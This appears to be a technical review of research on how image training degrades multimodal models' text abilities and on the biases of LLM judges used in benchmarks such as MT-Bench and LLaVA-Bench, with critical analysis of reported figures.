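Li and colleagues built their proposed remedy from 5,084 questions about images, with no text-only data. About half the questions concern graphs from scientific papers. The rest come from a data set meant to discourage models from describing things that aren't there, so some ask about objects missing from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered each question four times, with enough randomness that the answers differed.

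Google's Gemini Pro then rated every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, after writing out its reasons. Li and colleagues avoided GPT-4 because it also judges the benchmarks, and training on its ratings might only teach the model to write answers that GPT-4 scores highly. For each question, they added up ratings such as helpfulness and correctness, and took the answer with the highest total as the preferred one. The rejected answer had to score at least two points lower, and a question with no such answer produced no pair.

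They compared four ways of using this material:

- Plain fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given answer. The paper is inconsistent about whether Gemini wrote these answers or they came from the source data sets.
- SteerLM adds a description of the desired quality to each prompt, based on Gemini's ratings, and trains on the model's own answers.
- Rejection sampling trains only on the best of the four answers.
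- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability that the original LLaVA assigns to it, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the original LLaVA. Plain fine-tuning on answers from another source has no such constraint and can shift the model toward text it would not have produced before.

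### Which scores registered the damage

The table gives the results for the 13B models. MM-Bench is a multiple-choice test about images. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. LLaVA-RLHF is an earlier attempt by other researchers to improve LLaVA with human preferences.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
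| Vicuna-1.5 | 6.57 | 81.4 | – | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.99 | 79.3 | 36.3 | 73.1 | 67.4 | 0.859 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.18 | 81.0 | 37.2 | 76.8 | 60.1 | 0.869 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.01 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 63.7 | 65.4 | 0.850 |
| SteerLM | 5.70 | 68.8 | 35.2 | 67.0 | 65.1 | 0.878 |
| Rejection sampling | 6.22 | 74.9 | 38.0 | 70.6 | 67.6 | 0.883 |
| DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 79.1 | 66.8 | 0.870 |

Plain fine-tuning best supports the argument. It lowered LLaVA's score by almost a point on MT-Bench and 29 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 2 points on MM-Bench and almost nothing on POPE. A developer who saw only the MM-Bench and POPE scores would probably have released that model. With SteerLM, the POPE score rose while both text scores fell.

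MM-Vet scores also did not show the damage. The plainly fine-tuned model scored 36.5, slightly above the original LLaVA, while its LLaVA-Bench score dropped by more than 9 points. Jing and colleagues found a similar difference when they removed the open-ended conversations from the training data of the smaller LLaVA. Its LLaVA-Bench score fell from 63.4 to 50.0, but its MM-Vet score fell only from 30.5 to 29.0, and its scores on short-answer image tests stayed about the same or rose. A model that has become curt loses much more on LLaVA-Bench, where how a model answers counts for more. A steady MM-Vet score is therefore weak evidence that a model still chats well.

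The judged scores also conflict. Rejection sampling raised LLaVA's MT-Bench and MM-Vet scores, which suggests a partial repair, but lowered its AlpacaEval and LLaVA-Bench scores, which suggests further harm. Li and colleagues ran each benchmark once and chose DPO's settings by their LLaVA-Bench scores, which is a reason for caution about the smaller differences and DPO's score of 79.1.

DPO did best on all four judged benchmarks, and on MT-Bench it scored higher than Vicuna. The same preference pairs also improved the smaller LLaVA, although the larger one had written the answers. The smaller model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.87 to 6.23, again just above the Vicuna it was built on, and its MM-Vet score rose from 30.5 to 39.8.

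Li and colleagues describe this as restoring and boosting the model's language ability. But repair alone can't raise the score above Vicuna's. DPO might have raised Vicuna's own score just as much, in which case LLaVA could still have all the damage from image training, masked by a separate improvement. Testing this would require applying DPO to Vicuna too, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

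### The correlation between MM-Vet and MT-Bench

Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.73 between MM-Vet and MT-Bench (n=7, p=0.1). They link it to both benchmarks' use of GPT-4 to assess answers against a gold standard. If the correlation held in general, models that improved on text would tend to improve on open-ended image questions too, and a developer could learn about one ability from the other.

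This correlation is weak evidence. A p-value of 0.1 means that unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in ten. The sample is also smaller than stated, because Vicuna cannot read images and has no MM-Vet score. The other six models' scores do give a correlation of 0.73, with a p-value close to 0.1, but it falls to 0.47 without the DPO model.

The correlations for the other columns are just as sensitive to single models. Over the same six models, MM-Bench and MT-Bench have a correlation of only 0.08, but this rises to about 0.66 without LLaVA-RLHF, which scored well below LLaVA-1.5 on MM-Bench but above it on MT-Bench. The low correlation is therefore weak support for the claim that multiple-choice tests miss text damage. Of the four image tests, LLaVA-Bench correlates most strongly with MT-Bench, at 0.91, or 0.85 without DPO. Four of the six models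 are further-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5, so even this figure may not hold for unrelated models.

### Flipped labels and irrelevant images

Two more experiments tested the remedy. In one, Li and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, retrained the model and reran MT-Bench.

| Share of pairs swapped | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 6.73 |
| 25% | 6.35 |
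| 50% | 6.26 |
| 75% | 5.99 |

They reasoned that if Gemini's ratings were mostly noise, swapping them would make little difference. The score fell steadily as more pairs were swapped, so they concluded that the ratings carry a real signal. The trend supports that conclusion, but the results with the most swapping are odd. With half the pairs swapped, the labels contain no information about which answer Gemini preferred, yet the model still scores 0.27 above the original LLaVA, more than a third of DPO's gain. With three quarters swapped, the training mostly rewards the answers that Gemini rated lower, yet the model does no worse than the original LLaVA. Either something other than the ratings raises the score, or MT-Bench results vary by a few tenths from one training run to the next.

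It is also unclear what Gemini's ratings measure. When Li and colleagues compared them with human preferences on 500 pairs of answers from the LLaVA-RLHF data, the correlations were below 0.1. They blame the human data, because when they checked it by hand they often couldn't find a clear winner. They may be right, but the evidence for the ratings still comes mainly from a higher score with another model judge rather than from agreement with people.

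The other experiment attached a random photograph to the MT-Bench questions, to imitate a user who has left an irrelevant picture in the conversation. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 5.92 and the DPO model 6.63. The 5.92 is often mistaken for LLaVA's ordinary MT-Bench score because the paper's introduction presents it that way, but the score without the photograph, given in the main results, is 5.99.

Adding the photograph lowered LLaVA's score by 0.07 and the DPO model's by 0.10, so distraction by the picture explains very little of the gap to Vicuna. Nearly all of the gap remains when the models see only text, as expected if training changed the language model. InstructBLIP, another multimodal model, scored 4.73 with the photograph, well below the 6.17 that Vicuna-7B scored without one. The cause is less clear here because InstructBLIP's score without the photograph isn't reported.

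### How the loss depends on the base model and the task

LLaVA's result does not hold for every language model. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, AAAI symposium, 2025) compares the language models extracted from three LLaVA versions with the originals on eight text tests. The two versions that used Vicuna stayed level or improved on most of the tests. The third, which used Mistral, a stronger model, got worse on seven of the eight.

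The effect also depended on the task. All three versions scored considerably lower on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but higher on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations. Ratzlaff and colleagues looked at 60 CommonsenseQA questions that only the image-trained versions answered correctly. For 60% of them, a picture could have shown the relevant knowledge, such as where cars drive at very high speed. Image training may therefore have taught the models something useful for text.

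This result partly supports Li and colleagues. Vicuna's scores mostly hold steady on the exam-style tests but fall on MT-Bench, as one would expect if exam questions miss the damage. But every model also scored lower on GSM8K, which has checkable answers and needs no judge. A developer has to test a model on text to find damage to its text abilities, but the test doesn't have to use a judge.

Ratzlaff and colleagues also found that they could repair the Mistral version without further training by mixing a small part of the original language model's weights back in. A mixing weight of 0.1 recovered most of the lost text performance and improved scores on three of the five image tests.

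### The writing-manner study

Jing and colleagues propose a more specific cause. The answers in the training data differ in vocabulary and sentence structure from what the language model would normally write. Training pushes the model to abandon its own style, and they suspect that it loses some ability along with that style. To test this, they had each language model rewrite the 158,000 open-ended image conversations in its own words and check that the meaning had not changed, then trained it on the result.

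The effect on text was small. On MT-Bench, the 7B LLaVA went from 5.98 to 6.04, and Qwen-VL, another multimodal model, went from 4.89 to 5.01. Each score averages two judge runs because GPT-4's marks vary, a precaution Li and colleagues did not take. Even so, the two papers' starting scores for nominally the same model differ by 0.11 (5.98 and 5.87), so a gain of 0.06 is hard to take seriously.

The image results are more convincing. LLaVA-7B's LLaVA-Bench score rose from 63.4 to 67.5 when it trained on answers rewritten in its own style, but only to 63.8 when Qwen rewrote them. Matching the model's style therefore seems to matter more than rewriting itself, at least on this benchmark.

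Jing and colleagues also show why developers don't avoid the problem by freezing the language model's weights during fine-tuning. Freezing them lowered LLaVA-7B's score from 64.3 to 45.5 on MM-Bench, but only from 63.4 to 58.8 on LLaVA-Bench.

### Do current models still lose text ability?

Many multimodal models lose some text ability during image training, though the amount varies widely. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the language models inside six released multimodal models with text-only counterparts. The table shows the difference in points. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas.

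| Multimodal model | Text-only counterpart | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 | −2.1 | +1.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | −7.9 | −11.9 | −2.3 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B | −8.9 | −12.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | −9.6 | −14.3 | −2.1 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B | −18.7 | −42.7 | 0.0 |

MMLU scores barely change, and three of the models improve. A developer who checked only MMLU would have seen no problem with Molmo2-O, which lost more than 40 points on school math. This is better evidence than LLaVA's that knowledge tests miss damage to text abilities, because it covers six models from several developers. The counterparts are not always the exact models that the developers started from, so some of each gap may have other causes.

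Choi and colleagues link the loss to the attention sink. When a language model processes a word, it divides its attention among the preceding positions, and many models put most of it on one position near the beginning. The median share is about 91% in Qwen3-8B, 76% in Qwen2.5-7B and 56% in Olmo-3-7B, calculated from the log-odds in the paper. Image training disturbs the sink, and models that start with a weaker one tend to lose more. The rank correlation with the IFEval loss is 0.97 over the six models and 0.88 over a wider set of 17. This could explain why the base model matters so much, as it did for Mistral and Vicuna, but they have not shown that the sink causes the loss. They also tried seven ways of mixing the original weights back into Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. None repaired the IFEval loss in the weaker-sink model, so the repair that worked for Mistral may not work in general.

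Developers often describe their own models more favorably. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that the developers preserved the language model's proficiency by mixing text-only data into the image training, and that their largest model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. The claim of preserved proficiency is compatible with the 5.4-point loss that Choi and colleagues measured in the 8B version, since that version improved on MMLU. A larger version, with 30 billion parameters, even gained 1.7 points on IFEval.

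*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) likewise claims that its model avoids the trade-off between text and vision, but its table of text results compares the model with other multimodal models. The comparison shows that the model is good at text for a multimodal model, but not whether image training made it worse at text.

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports that the language model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, dropped from 70.0 to 50.87 after the first stage of image training that changed the language model. Adding more code examples to that stage didn't help. A later stage that used only code restored the score, so the released model's score shows little sign of the severe loss midway through training.

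Extra text data is not always enough either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of models for Basque, making 17% of the training data text-only reduced the loss on Basque text but left a considerable gap. Repeated training can do more damage. Colasurdo (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B, which both reads and generates images. General text measures stayed flat after one round, but after three consecutive rounds the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was ten to a hundred times higher than at the start.

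Some kinds of image training do no visible harm. The method in *Staying VIGILant* (2026), which makes models rely more on the picture, changed MMLU and GSM8K scores by less than 0.2 points, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.3 between repeated runs. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) modestly supports the ranking of DPO above plain fine-tuning. Models trained with DPO on image data scored higher on MMLU than plainly fine-tuned ones and about the same on GSM8K.

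### Images or answers?

The damage may come more from the answers in the training data than from the images. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text and captioned pictures, but replaced the pictures with blank padding for one model in each pair. Within each pair, prediction error on ordinary text never differed by more than about 0.13%, and average scores on 15 text benchmarks were nearly the same, so the pictures did not in themselves make the models worse at text. However, these models trained on plenty of ordinary text throughout, while a finished chat model undergoing visual instruction tuning does not.

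Choi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further text-only training lost nothing on IFEval, while the image-trained version lost 9.6 points. But the two versions were trained on different answers as well as different inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, came closer to separating the two. They trained Llama models on 5,000 questions, using either images or written captions, with or without instructions about the format of the answer. Then they tested whether the models would label text exactly as instructed. Models trained without format instructions did worse, whether they had trained with images or captions. In a typical failure, the model judged a movie review correctly but no longer followed the instruction to answer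 only "positive" or "negative", and replied with a full sentence.

If the damage is often of this kind, that would help explain how 5,000 questions about graphs and photographs could raise LLaVA's score for writing, math and coding, even though they can't have taught it much about those subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that such training mainly changes the form of a model's answers and leaves its knowledge intact. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) provides similar evidence from image tasks, where skills that seemed lost after one round of training partly returned after training on a different task. MT-Bench can detect such a change in form, but its overall score doesn't distinguish it from a loss of ability.

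LLaVA-Bench may not register changes in how well a model follows format instructions. Shiono and colleagues added 5,000 examples with such instructions to LLaVA's usual training data, where they made up about 3% of the total. With these examples, the model based on Llama 2 included 59.8% of the required label words in its answers, up from 49.9%, but its LLaVA-Bench score fell from 50.4 to 49.4.

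## The case that the judge rewards order, length and familiar style

Agreement rates show how often a judge and people pick the same answer, but not why they differ. Sceptics argue that judges respond to features that have little to do with quality, such as where an answer appears in the prompt or how long it is. If they are right, a change in training could raise a model's score just by making its answers longer or more like the judge's own. To test for such a bias, researchers change one feature, keep everything else as constant as they can, and check whether the verdict changes.

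### The order of the answers

Zheng and colleagues ran several of these tests on their own method. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, with enough randomness that the two answers were similar but not identical. Each judge then compared the two answers in both orders. They also tried prompting the judges to score each answer instead of giving a verdict.

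| Judge | Prompt | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Standard | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Two scores | 51.2% | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Standard | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Two scores | 55.0% | 33.8% | 11.2% |
| Claude-v1 | Standard | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | Two scores | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% |

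All three judges tended to favor the first answer with the standard prompt. Part of Claude's bias came from the label "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favored the second answer more often than the first.

In one documented case, GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna to a question about business etiquette in Japan. Whichever answer came first, GPT-4 said it was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. Both explanations sound reasonable, which is a reason to be careful with the earlier finding that human raters who disagreed with GPT-4's verdicts often accepted its explanations.

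The test is deliberately hard, and people could not always tell the answers apart either. On ordinary pairs, the bias depends on how close the models are. GPT-4 was consistent in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude. Consistency also varied by subject, at 86% for both math and coding, 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. So position bias is worst in close comparisons on open-ended questions, where developers most need a judge.

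The simplest remedy for order bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Comparing six models on all 160 MT-Bench turns then takes 4,800 judgments instead of 2,400, while single-answer grading needs only 960. Swapping turns every reversal into a tie, which can hide a small but real difference. Assigning the order at random requires no extra judgments, but individual verdicts stay biased and the errors cancel only over many questions.

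Zheng and colleagues tried two costlier remedies. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but it quadrupled the cost of each judgment and left GPT-4's agreement with people about the same. They also trained Vicuna-13B to judge, using 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Its consistency rose from about 16% to 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's without the examples, but few developers have that many human votes.

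### Position bias in newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used three sets of answer pairs. The MT-Bench set has 2,391 comparisons and their original human verdicts. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness, on subjects including math and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

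All 21 judges received the same pairwise prompt at temperature 0, and most had their built-in reasoning turned off or tightly limited. None is a GPT-4 release from 2023, so the results don't apply directly to the judge that produced most of the scores discussed so far.

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues presented each MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculated

position bias = | P(first answer wins) − 0.5 |

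A judge that ignores order gets 0. A value of 0.192 means that, leaving ties aside, one position won about 69% of the time. The paper also reports the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which swapping the order changed the verdict. Its third measure, test–retest reliability, is how well a judge reproduces its verdicts when it grades the same material again, with 1 meaning perfect repetition. The table shows nine of the judges, with all figures from the MT-Bench set.

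| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 0.954 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 7.8% | 0.955 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 0.889 |
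| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |

Position bias has not disappeared, and a judge's general ability doesn't predict it well. Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all have a bias below 0.05 because all three are built to reason before answering, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Models from the same provider can also differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias of all, at 0.002, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second highest.

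The bias figure can be low even when a judge is very unstable, because reversals in favor of the first answer cancel reversals in favor of the second. Minimax M2.7 has a bias of only 0.020, but it changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B, so a single verdict from either judge is about equally unreliable. Over many questions, Minimax M2.7's reversals add noise without systematically favoring either position.

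These flip rates are well below the 35% that GPT-4 had in 2023, but the two tests aren't equally hard. The audit's MT-Bench pairs come from six models of very different quality, so many are easy to judge, while the 2023 test used nearly identical answers. On JudgeBench's harder pairs, the median flip rate rose from 9% to 17%. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly more consistent.

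Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit and also the most biased towards one position. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox, though it is easily explained, since a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. They advise developers to check that a judge with test–retest reliability above 0.95 also has position bias below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

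"Visual Instruction Tuning", which introduced LLaVA-Bench, reports that the relative score barely moved when GPT-4 graded one set of answers three times. That stability doesn't rule out order bias, because the scores would have been just as stable if GPT-4 had favored the first answer every time.

### The fixed order in LLaVA-Bench

The order of the answers can bias LLaVA-Bench scores, because the judge always sees the GPT-4 reference answer first and the tested model's answer second. This cannot happen with the usual MT-Bench score or the MM-Vet score, where the judge grades one answer at a time.

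LLaVA-Bench also has the judge give two scores, the format in which GPT-4 did worst in the 2023 test. In that test, it favored the first of two similar answers 46.2% of the time and the second 2.5%. If it behaves at all similarly on LLaVA-Bench, it scores the reference answers too high and the tested models' answers too low.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference answers deserve an average mark of 9 and two tested models deserve 6 and 7. The models' relative scores should be 66.7 and 77.8. If the reference answer comes first, and the order adds 0.3 to its mark and takes 0.3 from each model's, the scores become 61.3 and 72.0. Both models lose between five and six points, but their ranking stays the same and the gap between them hardly changes. A model exactly as good as the reference answers would score 93.5 instead of 100.

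A fixed order is therefore a bigger problem for claims about how close a model comes to GPT-4 than for comparisons between two models, though it could still distort those comparisons somewhat. Order matters more when two answers are similar in quality, so a strong model may lose more marks than a weak one, and the scores would then understate improvements near the top of the scale. Grading the In-the-Wild set in both orders would take only 60 extra judgments per model, but the results would no longer be comparable with published scores.

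### Longer answers

To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information and inserted the new version before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed in 2 (8.7%). All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures were not random. In one example, a padded answer about molecular biology defined transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer as more comprehensive, while GPT-4 flagged the redundancy and chose the shorter answer.

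GPT-4's result is good, but the test is small and the padding is crude. With 2 failures in 23, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 28%. In the molecular biology example, the added items have the word "rephrased" in their headings, which makes them easy to spot. A judge that detects this kind of padding might still reward an answer that makes the same point three times in different paragraphs.

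Zheng and colleagues' only remedy for verbosity bias is an instruction in the pairwise prompt to ignore length. The single-answer prompt has no such instruction, and they did not repeat the padding test with that prompt.

Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias differently, by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The highest correlation for any judge was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that length is a much smaller problem than it was in 2023, at least with their prompt, and that developers no longer need to make it their top priority when they check a judge.

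That may be true, but unlike the padding test, this test doesn't hold quality constant. The correlations are also surprisingly low. Answers in Alpaca's training data average 65 tokens, while those in Vicuna's average 373, and Vicuna is much the better model. Even an unbiased judge should usually prefer the longer answer in pairs from these two, which should produce some positive correlation across the whole set. The correlation is almost exactly zero for all 21 judges, which may reflect the mix of answers or how the researchers calculated it. Repeating the padding test on current judges would be more convincing.

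In two of the three benchmarks, MT-Bench and LLaVA-Bench, the judge's instructions are to reward detail, so it is hard to tell whether a higher mark for a longer answer comes from bias or from following those instructions. The score can still mislead a developer who reads it as a measure of helpfulness, since users often want a short answer.

MM-Vet doesn't require detail, but it may reward length in another way. One of the graded examples given to the judge includes a wrong value that isn't penalized. If the judge generalizes from that example, a model can gain marks by offering several possible answers.

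### The judge's own style

Self-preference is harder to test. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates each judge gave models with the win rates people gave them. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged its own answers than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher.

The researchers nevertheless did not conclude that judges favor their own answers. GPT-3.5 didn't, and the other two judges also favored some other models. The data were limited and the differences small. A high win rate might also mean that the judge noticed real strengths that human raters missed. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and the researchers saw no easy way to do this.

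Norman and colleagues did not measure self-preference either, but they cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that language models recognize and favor their own text. The 2023 figures alone are weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable.

Developers who use these benchmarks are more likely to be testing models that learned from GPT-4's writing, such as LLaVA, than GPT-4 itself. OpenAI's models wrote LLaVA's instruction examples, and Liu and colleagues say the only human annotations in the process were a few examples they designed by hand as a guide. When GPT-4 judges LLaVA, it therefore grades answers in a style close to its own.

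Similarly, the small Vicuna scored well on MT-Bench after training on only 3,000 conversations, which the researchers selected for having at least three GPT-4 turns. GPT-4 may have rewarded its own style, but its conversations may also have been unusually good training examples, and the score doesn't separate the two explanations.

On LLaVA-Bench, self-preference could both lower and raise a model's score. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, so a preference for its own text would raise their marks and lower every model's relative score. A model trained on GPT-4's writing would lose less, because the preference would also raise the marks of its own answers. OpenFlamingo, which had no instruction tuning on images, would not get this benefit. Self-preference could therefore widen LLaVA's lead over models like OpenFlamingo, though it should matter less when comparing two LLaVA versions trained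 on similar text.

MM-Vet is probably the least exposed of the three. Its judge compares each reply with an answer that a person wrote or found online, and a short factual reply leaves little room for style. For the other two, a developer could use a judge from a different company, but the scores would then not be comparable with older ones. Zheng and colleagues proposed no remedy.

### Wrong answers that look right

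A mistake in an answer can also mislead the judge, as the test on ten math questions described earlier showed. Having GPT-4 solve the problem first, or giving it a reference answer, reduced its errors but did not eliminate them. All the graded answers in that test came from two fairly weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B.

One of the remaining errors shows why solving the problem first isn't enough. The problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One answer gave the correct count of 19, from −14 to 4, while the other found the correct range but counted 20 integers in it. GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently, but it reproduced the second answer's working, including the wrong count, and marked the correct answer wrong. When given the question without the two answers, it answered 19.

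The problem also occurs with logic questions. In one, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the model has to say whether bananas cost more than both. Two models wrongly said no. GPT-4 called both answers accurate and chose the one with the clearer explanation, although it answered the question correctly when asked separately.

Having the judge solve the problem first takes little extra compute, since it only makes the judge's reply longer. A reference answer takes an extra model call for each question, but a developer can reuse it for every model tested. Reference answers only help with questions that have a checkable solution.

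MM-Vet is the best protected because people supplied its reference answers. LLaVA-Bench is less protected because its judge grades GPT-4's answer alongside the tested model's instead of treating it as correct. If GPT-4's answer contains a mistake, the judge may accept it, as it did with the inequality, and mark down a model that answered correctly.

Newer judges are much better at recognizing correct answers. On JudgeBench, where guessing would be right half the time, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 66.7% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 75.1% and GPT-5.4 in 81.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%, without a reference answer and with little or no reasoning before the verdict. The scores cover creative writing and analysis as well as math, but the best current judges have reduced this weakness. Developers who still use an older judge to keep results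 comparable do not get this benefit.

### Choosing a judge by its agreement with people

The same audit shows that a judge can agree well with human preferences and still be poor at recognizing correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, where it agreed with people 84.1% of the time, but 20th on JudgeBench, where it picked the correct answer in 66.4% of cases. Norman and colleagues report a largest change in rank of 14 places in their summary, but their detailed results show Llama dropping 15. Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all three sets.

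Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the judges are so close together on MT-Bench that a tiny difference can move one several places. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, but from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama's fall is more meaningful, because its kappa dropped from 0.465 to 0.283 while most other judges' values rose. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but clearly different values on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606).

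Norman and colleagues also argue that percentages of agreement make judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its percentage. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain most of it. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 85% agreement and a chance rate of one third, the kappa formula gives 0.78, well above the value of about 0.48 that the audit reports for a judge at that level. Ties are the likelier explanation for the difference. The audit's percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while its kappas appear to include them. GPT-4's 66% agreement from 2023 does count ties, and with that figure the formula gives 0.49. The audit's result therefore mostly reflects the already known gap between agreement with and without ties. Its practical conclusion still holds,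 since a kappa near 0.5 is only moderate agreement.

The highest agreement with MT-Bench's human votes was 85.1%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 85% for GPT-4 in 2023. The more likely explanation is that the votes are too inconsistent for a better judge to stand out, though it is also possible that judges have not become better at predicting these preferences in three years. A developer choosing between current judges will learn little from their agreement with these votes and would benefit from also testing them on answers known to be right or wrong.

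## Do the scores track instruction following?

A reply can be correct and well written without following the user's instructions, for example if it has five sentences when the user asked for two. A two-sentence reply would follow that instruction even if it were dull and contained a factual mistake. MT-Bench, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet each give an answer a single score, so whether a higher score means better instruction following depends on how the judge weighs instruction following against correctness and writing quality.

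### What goes into one mark

Zheng and colleagues designed MT-Bench partly to test instruction following. Yet the standard single-answer prompt doesn't include it among the six qualities, from helpfulness to level of detail, that the judge combines into one rating. The judge decides how much, if at all, following instructions counts toward helpfulness or relevance. The pairwise prompt does instruct the judge to prefer the assistant that better follows the user's instructions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that MT-Bench combines several kinds of helpfulness in one number.

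A short program could check the Hawaii follow-up, in which every sentence must start with the letter A, by splitting the text into sentences and reading the first letter of each. If nine sentences out of ten comply, the program reports a failure, or 90% compliance if it counts sentences. The judge has no rule for how many points to deduct for the tenth sentence. But the program would pass ten sentences that start with A and have nothing to do with Hawaii, which the judge should penalize. Even if a model ignores the letter requirement and gets a 1 instead of a 9, its MT-Bench score falls by only 8/160, or 0.05.

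*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied how judges weigh different qualities on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions on which a judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4. Four judges rated style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and also gave an overall verdict. Across the tested models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness.

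These correlations alone don't prove much, because better models tend to be better at most things, and a judge that already likes an answer may rate its style highly for that reason. In a second, more convincing experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered every answer from their best-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge the results. The score fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer, by 63% when they compressed the answers as much as possible, and by 96% when they made them sarcastic.

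It is hard to defend penalizing brevity almost five times as much as a factual error, even though one false statement in a long answer may deserve only a modest penalty and heavy compression can make an answer less useful. Feuer and colleagues caution that they tested only Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o mini is a fairly weak judge by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to MT-Bench.

### Small data sets and imitation models

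The small Vicuna trained on about 3,000 conversations almost matched the fully trained version on MT-Bench, despite scoring much lower on MMLU, which tests knowledge. A third version, trained on half the full data, scored slightly above both on MT-Bench (6.04) and between them on MMLU (44.1).

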